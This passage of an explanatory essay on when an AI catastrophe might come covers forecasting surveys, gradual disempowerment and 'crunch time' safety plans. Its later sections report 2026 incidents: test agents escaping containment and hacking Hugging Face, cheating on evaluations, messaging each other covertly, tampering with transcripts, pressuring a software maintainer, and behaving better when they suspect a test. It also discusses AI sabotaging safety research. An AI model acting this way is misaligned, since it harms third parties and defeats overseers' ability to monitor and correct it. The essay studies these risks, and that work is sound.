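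Culture could change as well. In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would become poor or die out. Groups that live on AI labour could hold such beliefs and still prosper. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another, because companies that employ nobody could lobby a state that doesn't need their former workers, and AI-written media could persuade voters that this is progress. But the same connections could also protect people, since voters who still controlled the state could tax the companies and regulate the media.

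The process could begin before AGI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. It also warns against treating every case of deference to AI as a loss of power. Following an AI's advice does harm if the advice distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, but otherwise it may be no worse than following a doctor's.

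### Would people give up control willingly?

In *Pillars To Convergence* (2023), Phillip John Middleton, who spent 46 years as an insurance broker, expects people to hand over control to AI eagerly. He thinks AI will succeed mainly by being very persuasive and by having a better record than people. If one surgeon succeeds 96% of the time and an AI-guided robot 99%, most patients will choose the robot. He imagines an AI winning a seat in Congress in 2070 after it answers every question better than its human opponents. In his account, companies that let AI make their decisions earn more, and others copy them.

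Middleton thinks that by then children will have grown up trusting an AI companion, and people will welcome being governed by AI as a relief. He still calls this an existential catastrophe from the standpoint of 2023, and gives a 50% chance that today's society would judge the result to have permanently damaged humanity's potential.

The surgeon example is convincing because patients can compare success rates and choose a human next time. Voters could also remove an elected AI at the next election. The essay says less about why people would give up the power to reverse these choices, which is what would turn popular delegation into a catastrophe. Competition might be the reason, because a company that could in theory switch back to human managers might go bankrupt if it did.

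### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this kind of process is more likely to give a few people nearly all the power than to disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that people will own the AI. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If it does earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AI, and governments could tax anything left over. Owners' spending would also determine what AI produces.

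Davidson doesn't find this outcome comforting, because most people own very little capital. But he guesses that a scenario in which researchers solve technical alignment and every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Owning something on paper doesn't always mean controlling it. Ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that state may no longer need its citizens. British officials still collect taxes for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King can't decide how to spend them. But English kings lost their power in open conflict. Charles I was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Their example shows that a ruler can keep a title and have little power, but it doesn't suggest that powerful people would fail to notice they were losing control.

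Rob Wiblin raised the ownership objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud thinks ordinary competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. Owners who insisted on understanding and approving what their AI did would earn less than those who let it do whatever was most profitable.

How fast that happened would depend on how much growth owners gave up by being cautious. Suppose cautious owners start with 90% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 15%. Their share would fall to half after about 24 years. If everyone else's wealth grew by only 7%, it would take about 116 years, and a small tax on that wealth could stop the shift altogether. Davidson complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't say how strong this competitive pressure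 would be.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, makes a similar objection about voters. It accepts that AI may come to control a large part of the economy, but expects people to keep the power they clearly have today to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about whether a vote would still change anything once the state could function without the voters, so *How to Count AIs* could be right about earlier decades and *Gradual Disempowerment* about later ones. Voters who wanted a permanent share of AI's profits, or a legal limit on automating the army, would do better to demand it while governments still need them.

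### Would anyone notice in time?

Aligned AI might warn people before it was too late. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the US, China and the main AI companies could lose power if they had truthful superintelligent advisers. The advisers would tell them what was coming and help them agree on a response, and only a few dozen people would have to cooperate.

Leaders already often ignore good advice. A president might accept a bad outcome in 50 years in return for 20 years of power. An AI adviser that belongs to a ministry or a company might also be aligned with the institution rather than the person who runs it. Even leaders who all want to stop may disagree about how much each should give up.

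Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. A minority insists on truthful AI, but others take its warnings as attacks on their status, and the minority's share of the world's resources shrinks.

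He still doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for decades. Millions of superintelligent AIs could spend those years working on alignment. If they were reasonably trustworthy, they would probably make progress, and their successors would be more trustworthy. If they sabotaged the work, the result would be an ordinary AI takeover. The problem would persist mainly if people knew how to build better AI and decided not to.

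In October 2026, CBS News covered gradual disempowerment under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Davidson expects nearly the opposite, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Whether they respond in time depends on whether they suffer before or after they lose their influence. In the five steps above, the government automates its army while most people may still be comfortable. If they don't object until they are worse off, they could be too late, even though the process took 30 years.

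Jedlička thinks people would object much earlier. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight over it. Different countries would take different paths, and he expects some changes to be reversed. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

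This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But most of the historical evidence comes from periods when factories and armies needed people, which is why strikes and mutinies worked. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right that AI would remove this source of power, resistance would be most effective in the early years of automation. Resistance could also turn violent, and a civil war between supporters and opponents of AI might do more damage than the slow decline that resistance was meant to prevent.

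### How long would the gap be?

The gap between AGI and a catastrophe depends heavily on which catastrophe it is:

| Route | Likely gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic or cyberattack | Negative or short | People can misuse AI that isn't general, and defences may lag after AGI too |
| War | Negative or short | Leaders may act on their expectations of AGI, or on a rival's lead once it exists |
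| Seizure of power by a small group | Slightly negative, or up to a few years | AI must first replace most of the people who could refuse orders |
| Damage to public reasoning | No gap of its own | It does permanent harm mainly by making other catastrophes harder to prevent |
| Gradual disempowerment | Decades, with no clear date | Institutions adopt AI at different speeds, and people may be able to reverse it for a long time |

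A negative gap can be impossible to measure. If a pandemic or a war destroyed civilisation in 2029, people might never build AGI, and there would be no AGI date to measure from. Forecasters would need to count such a future separately, because adding a gap to an AGI timeline would miss it.

Under gradual disempowerment, the catastrophe has no obvious date, even though AGI does. Suppose a country automates its army in 2040, AI writes most of its laws by 2048, and voters try to reverse this in 2065 and fail. A historian could defend any of those years as the date of the catastrophe. The point of no return might be 2040, 25 years before anyone tested whether the voters still had power.

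Because the routes differ so much, an average gap can be misleading. Suppose Clara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She assigns 4 percentage points to the years before AGI, 6 to the first five years after it, and 10 to the period more than 20 years after it. Her median gap could then be anywhere from 5 to 20 years, a period in which she gives a catastrophe no chance.

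## How do forecasters estimate when a catastrophe would happen?

Few people forecast the date of an AI catastrophe directly. Anyone who wants a date usually has to work it out from three estimates: when AGI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is to follow, and how long the gap would be. The formula below multiplies the three for each possible year of AGI, *a*, and then adds up the results for all the years, which is what Σ means:

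P(catastrophe by year *t*) = Σ P(AGI in *a*) × P(catastrophe follows, given AGI in *a*) × P(gap is at most *t* − *a*).

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2030, a 30% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. If it arrives, there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe follows. If the gap between AGI and the catastrophe is 2 years, the catastrophe would come in 2032 or 2042. The risk by 2035 is therefore 50% × 20% = 10%, and the risk by 2050 is 80% × 20% = 16%. If the gap is 15 years, the catastrophe would come in 2045 or 2055.

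| Gap | Risk by 2035 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 15 years | 0% | 10% | 16% |

A survey that asked only about 2100 would get the same answer in both cases.

The formula leaves out catastrophes that come before AGI. These need a separate term, and they also make AGI a little less likely. For example, a 3% chance of a catastrophe before 2030 would reduce the other probabilities to 97% of their original values. With a 2-year gap, the risk by 2035 would be 3% + (0.97 × 10%) = 12.7%.

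The formula can also be applied to real forecasts, such as Scott Alexander's on Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates how long after AGI the point of no return would come, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. For a rough answer, we can treat 2027, 2030, 2039 and 2070 as equally likely years for AGI, and 1.5, 6, 25 and 100 years as equally likely gaps, which fits his percentages. Of the 16 combinations, 6 put the point of no return before 2050 and 12 put it before 2100. His 20% therefore splits into 7.5% before 2050, 7.5% between 2050 and 2100, and 5% later.

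If the longest gap were 60 years instead of 100, only about 1% would come after 2100. The result depends heavily on the length of the long gaps, which is probably the hardest part to estimate.

### Does the risk depend on when AGI arrives?

Most surveys ask for a single probability of catastrophe, whenever AGI arrives. A few years ago, a forecaster started an online thread to ask how the risk varies with the arrival date, and offered these exploratory figures:

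| AGI arrives | Chance of this | Chance of existential catastrophe if so | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.7% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |

The total risk is about 50%. The arrival dates now look much too late, but the conditional risks can still be useful. Suppose someone keeps those risks and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% in the 2030s, 8% between 2040 and 2060, and 2% later. The total risk rises only to 57%, but if catastrophe would follow soon after AGI, the risk before 2040 rises from 21% to about 53%. For someone with these views, faster AI progress mostly changes when the catastrophe would happen.

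### The ten years after powerful AI

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave estimates for the ten years after people build powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die in that time and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, so about half of the 46% didn't involve one.

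Other people can combine these figures with their own timelines, because the ten years start when the AI arrives. In the worked example, 46% would become at least 23% by 2040 and 37% by 2050. The figures don't show how the risk is spread within the ten years, or how much comes afterwards. Christiano told a reader that almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years, but that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

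He also warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He wrote that people should treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported a similar remark he made on a podcast, where he gave a "50/50 chance of doom shortly after" AI reaches human level. The headline included the 50% figure but omitted "shortly after".

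People can also agree about the near-term risk while disagreeing about the total risk. Vitalik Buterin said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12%, with at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. One of Christiano's readers thought Buterin put far too much of the risk before 2050. The reader gave a 60% chance of doom, five times Buterin's figure, but only a 10% chance of extinction by 2050.

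### Multiplying a chain of conditions

In his 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six conditions for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each one assuming that the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI that makes plans and understands strategy | 65% |
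| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it aligned is much harder than making it misaligned but still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do serious damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

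The first row is an AI timeline. Dividing the 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if such AI is possible before 2070. Someone who now expects it by 2030 should probably also raise some of the later probabilities, which would put the risk above 8%. AI that arrived in 2030 would have 40 years to cause a catastrophe before Carlsmith's deadline, compared with five years for AI that arrived in 2065.

Critics of such chains warn of the "multiple-stage fallacy". People tend to give each step a moderate probability, and multiplying many moderate probabilities always gives a small one. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, even if anyone who accepted the first five should be nearly certain of the sixth. Reviewers who all used Carlsmith's steps still reached totals about six orders of magnitude apart.

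An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of several steps also depends on whether those steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. If six steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 26%. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 26% if catastrophe requires all six, but 74% if survival does. People who are very worried about AI often think survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

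*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more recent chain of estimates. It puts a 90% chance on people building superintelligent agents, a 30% chance on ordinary training leaving them catastrophically misaligned, and a 30% chance on better methods failing to fix this. Multiplying these gives about 8%, and other ways of avoiding disaster bring it down to 2.6%. The post gives roughly another 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways "in the near future". The 2.6% has no deadline, so comparing it with Carlsmith's figure for 2070 requires guessing how much of the risk comes before then.

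### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 in which superforecasters and specialists estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they asked about both extinction and catastrophes that kill at least 10% of people within a five-year period. The questions covered several dates up to 2100.

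| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were. They also gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, possibly because people are less careful when nobody can check their answers for decades.

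The participants finished their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and AI then progressed much faster than they expected. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert predicted 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred.

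This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' AGI timelines, but a weaker reason to distrust their extinction estimates, because someone can misjudge how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't kill everyone. If AGI comes decades earlier than they expected, though, there will be more time for something to go wrong before 2100, so their risk forecasts for 2100 should probably rise.

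Repeated surveys can detect changes of view like this. The institute began surveying a new panel of AI experts in June 2025. The first three rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

### Bringing sceptics and worriers together

Some critics of the tournament thought the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough on the arguments for AI risk, and others thought the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller follow-up in which 22 people worked on the disagreement for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

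The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

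The sceptics read background material and questioned AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. They then looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts on four questions.

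The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4. The groups' final ranges nearly overlapped, with the highest sceptic estimate at 2% and the lowest estimate in the concerned group at 2.4%.

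Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of this, because both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The median pair did not expect their disagreement to shrink much by 2030 either. The best crux for bringing them together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world by the end of 2030. For two participants whom the report calls Blake and Yael, it would work like this:

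| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Both thought the evaluators probably wouldn't find these abilities. On average, the answer would therefore reduce their disagreement by about one point, or 5%, mostly because Yael would become less worried if the evaluators found nothing.

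The two groups also viewed history differently. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about how often the arrival of humans had wiped out other large mammals, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* replied that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory, because the historical record is against them. Another thought that a long argument's failure to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. Both points seem fair, although the superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions about the next year or two.

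### How much of the dispute is about timing?

The groups came much closer together when the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
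| AI outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' in the first row but only a third higher in the third row. The third row differs from the first in both period and outcome. Its outcome includes extinction, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI, so sceptics who thought that some people would always survive could still give it a high probability.

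The second row helps to separate the two changes because it covers a lesser disaster with the same deadline. The concerned group's estimate is still 32 times the sceptics', so broadening the outcome probably explains only part of the convergence. Timing seems to explain a lot of the rest. The concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100, while the sceptics spread their 30% more evenly over the millennium. If the sceptics' risk were constant from year to year, it would total less than 3% by 2100.

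The sceptics and the concerned group also seem to agree that powerful AI is likely to arrive this century. The median sceptic thought this very likely, but didn't expect AI to displace humans until 350 years after the century ended. (Not everyone saw displacement as a bad outcome.) Even if the two groups' AGI timelines were decades apart, most of the difference in when they expected displacement would remain unexplained, so they must have had very different estimates of the time between AGI and displacement.

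Rosenberg and colleagues report two reasons sceptics gave for expecting a long gap. Some thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and some expected that many tasks would still require humans. The Forecasting Research Institute says it would like to study the sceptics' expectation of a long gap further.

Besides the date, the two groups disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Few people have well-formed views about the year 2900, so the similarity between the 30% and 40% estimates may partly be luck.

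*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. This supports the idea that timing matters, but the evidence comes from a single podcast, and the language models often had to fill in premises that the guests hadn't stated.

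### Why are these forecasts weak?

**There is no base rate.** Forecasters usually start by asking how often similar things have happened, but humans have never gone extinct or built AGI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected the nearest comparisons he could find, including past inventions, faulty products, asteroids and what humans did to other species. He estimated the risk of extinction over the first 10 years of superhuman AGI, over the first 50 years, and in total:

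| How he averaged the comparisons | First 10 years | First 50 years | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.13% |

The choice of average changes the 50-year risk by a factor of more than 100. It also changes the timing, since the first 10 years account for about a fifth of the total risk in the first row and about a twentieth in the second. Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough exercise and warns that it involves many subjective choices.

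The comparison with other species shows how hard it is to get a date from history. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived, over roughly 36,000 years. Freitas-Groff assumes that AGI would act much faster than early humans and uses estimates of computing power to convert the timescale. A different conversion could move the same extinctions from the first decade after AGI to a later century.

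A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, who either loses the bet or isn't alive to collect, so we could learn little about the probability of extinction from its price. One solution is for an investor to pay someone worried about extinction now and be repaid later if humanity survives. Suppose the investor could otherwise safely earn 4% a year, which would turn $100 into $148 over ten years. If the investor hands over $100 today and thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will be dead in ten years, the repayment would have to be $185 to break even, because 80% of $185 is $148. But the repayment also depends on whether the investor trusts the worried person to repay, which could easily matter more than the risk of extinction.

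Organisers can also reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. They can pay these rewards while everyone is still alive, but the rewards encourage people to guess the consensus even when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

**Forecasters have little experience with periods of 75 years or more.** Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions whose answers could be checked within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days. Experts have beaten simple extrapolation on some 25-year questions, but they were much less accurate than on short-term ones. We don't know how much worse they would be over 75 years, let alone 1,000.

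**The endpoints are vague or impossible to confirm.** The 2024 study defines collapse precisely, but nobody could confirm that a collapse had lasted the required million years. Its question about AI displacing humans is when AI will have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, and two people watching the same events could give answers decades apart. Even the question about METR, which is supposed to have an answer by the end of 2030, is unclear. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI would count as avoiding shutdown if its copies restarted one another, or whether it would have to break into secure private computers, which is much harder.

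**A single distant deadline hides the gap between AGI and catastrophe.** As the worked example showed, a 2-year gap and a 15-year gap can give the same risk by 2100. Forecasters can avoid this problem by assuming a fixed arrival date for AGI and estimating the risk by several later dates. But if the last of those dates were 2100, the estimates would leave out most of the risk that a typical sceptic in the 2024 study expected.

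## What could safety work achieve between AGI and the point of no return?

People can use the time after AGI to prevent a catastrophe only until they reach the point of no return:

usable time = date of the point of no return − date of AGI.

If AGI arrives in 2030 and catastrophe comes in 2050, but people lose control in 2031, they can use only the first of those 20 years to prevent it. The usable time is about five months in *AI 2027*, while Scott Alexander's median estimate puts the point of no return 10 years after AGI. If people lose their influence before AGI arrives, there is no usable time.

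Usable time is valuable if it lets people do things they can't do today. By then, they might have AI that can do safety research, real examples of dangerous AI to study, and a public that has seen enough to demand action.

### Using AI to make AI safe

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, Cotra described a plan she sees in the public safety documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Once AI starts to automate AI research, a company would move much of its AI labour from building better AI to protecting people from it. Cotra calls this period "crunch time". Each generation of AI would help people control the next, and AI could also work on alignment, fix flaws in critical software, develop defences against pandemics, or help rival governments find a compromise.

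Many people who worry about AI find this plan absurd because it relies on AI to solve a problem that AI creates. Cotra replies that people have often done this with general-purpose technologies, such as cars, which both criminals and the police use. She worries more about the time available, since by default there might be only 12 months between AI that automates AI research and a superintelligence nobody can control.

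Crunch time could begin before AGI, because an AI can be very good at AI research without matching humans at everything. AI already does some safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could match the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme at finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. This was a good task for AI because it is easy to check whether an attack on a safeguard worked.

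Cotra's plan assumes there will be a period when AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollable. It also assumes that people will notice this period approaching, and that it will last at least six months to a year even if nobody slows AI development. The plan would fail if AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

Using AI for safety work also depends on which abilities it develops first. AI might become brilliant at making other AI learn efficiently while remaining useless for anything else. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such a narrow AI couldn't take over. Cotra answered that it might discover a training method that quickly produced a general superintelligence, and the company would have spent its last safe months with AI that couldn't help with safety work. She expects AI to be most useful for safety work that resembles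 ordinary machine learning research, and less useful for philosophy or policy.

Finally, people have to get honest work out of AI they don't fully trust. Wiblin thought this would be hardest for alignment research, where a misaligned AI has an obvious reason to cheat. Cotra thinks the problem is just as bad elsewhere, because an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a pathogen has a reason to do poor work on vaccines.

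Even if all these assumptions hold, Cotra thinks the companies may not go through with the plan, and she considers this the most likely way for it to fail. Wiblin notes in his summary of the interview that no company had committed to devoting a particular share of its AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant researchers might assign only 100 of them to it.

If the company assigned half of them instead, safety would get 500 times as much labour. But safety researchers also need compute for experiments. If their work follows Greenblatt's formula for AI research, 500 times the labour with the same compute would produce only about 30 times the progress. A useful commitment would therefore have to include chips as well as labour.

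### Three months or three years

AI can speed up thinking and coding far more than it can speed up a long experiment or a committee. Suppose a new safety technique needs 24 months of thinking and coding at human speed, 4 months to train and test a model, and 3 months for the company and a regulator to approve it. If AI speeds up only the thinking and coding, the time for one complete round falls like this:

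| Speed-up of thinking and coding | Time for one round | Rounds finished in 3 months | Rounds finished in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 months | 0 | 1 |
| 20 times | 8.2 months | 0 | 4 |
| 100 times | 7.2 months | 0 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 7 months | 0 | 5 |

In this example, three years with no help from AI would achieve more than three months with unlimited help. A company could run hundreds of projects in parallel during the three months, but none of them would finish. The number of rounds matters because researchers often learn what to try next from what went wrong last time.

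Three months could still be enough if people had done the slow parts beforehand. If the company and the regulator had already agreed which test results would justify using the technique, and researchers had designed a six-week test, a 20-fold speed-up would shorten the whole round to 2.7 months.

Real institutions have slow steps like these. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, where a grant proposal could go through up to four layers of staff before approval. She doubted this process would suit a sudden decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. Physical preparations can be slower still, so she suggests starting now on things like stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines.

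### What can people learn from real systems?

As AI gets closer to the systems that safety researchers worry about, they can watch what it does.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for material to help them cheat on the test. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research examined the agents' conduct for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators found that 1,206 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages, and that more than 700 had joined the attack (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

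OpenAI blamed the attack on four behaviours: the agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. Researchers had long worried about this kind of cheating, but they could now study how it combined with the other three behaviours in a real attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but its investigation led it to conclude that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Stronger containment might have prevented this attack, but models with the same tendencies could cause other kinds of harm wherever people deploy them.

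But the evidence was incomplete. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and couldn't question the model most involved. METR also found that agents had tampered with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful tampering.

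Evidence from weaker AI may also stop applying when it matters most. The agents in July were reckless, and people caught them. A more capable AI that sought power might behave well until it was likely to succeed in taking it, as the one in *AI 2027* does.

### Did anyone act on the warnings of 2026?

An alarming incident that does little damage could save lives if it persuades people to act in time. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and it was one of several such incidents that year.

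Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

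In July, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario and described the replay in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so a belief that nobody would get hurt can't fully explain its behaviour.

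The testers changed their procedures fairly quickly. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of them, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs its tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This took several teams between one and two months, which would be a large part of a three-month crunch time.

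OpenAI also announced improvements to its training, supervision and incident response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considered these steps good but prosaic, and complained that OpenAI had reflected very little on its decisions and safety culture.

OpenAI had already missed some warnings. Muncaster reports that OpenAI's agents first found a way to communicate with one another in May. In early July, a team responding to a security incident wiped out the agents' message board without knowing it existed, and the agents had a new one within days. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The public may therefore learn about a problem months after someone could first have recognised it.

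It is harder to tell whether the models improved. When AISI replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test.

The rules changed less than the procedures. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack because the relevant state laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Six AI companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026), but the agreement is voluntary.

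Opponents of regulation also responded to the attack. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within days, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download. Dozens of companies also formed an alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. A ban on open-weights models wouldn't have prevented this attack, because the main model involved was one OpenAI used only internally. But people who worry about open-weights models expect them to catch up within months, and the models' safeguards are sometimes easy to remove.

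The incidents did limited damage, so the modest political response doesn't prove that people would ignore something worse. A hacked hospital or power grid would get far more attention. But AI capable of causing a disaster big enough to change the law might also be much closer to being able to take over.

### How could people waste the time?

AI might produce safety research that looks sound but isn't. Cotra points out that a reviewer can read and approve a proposal in minutes, so a company can easily train AI to write proposals that reviewers like. But to find out whether a one-year plan works, someone has to carry it out. AI could therefore get good at convincing people before it gets good at solving the problem. When Epoch AI tested two models on inventing a training method, both overstated their results.

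A misaligned AI might also do bad work on purpose. People could check everything it did, but that would slow the research down. If checking added six months to each round in the earlier example, a 20-fold speed-up would allow only two rounds in three years instead of four. Checking less would give the AI more opportunities for sabotage. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people could still get useful work from the first such systems, which wouldn't yet be vastly smarter than humans.

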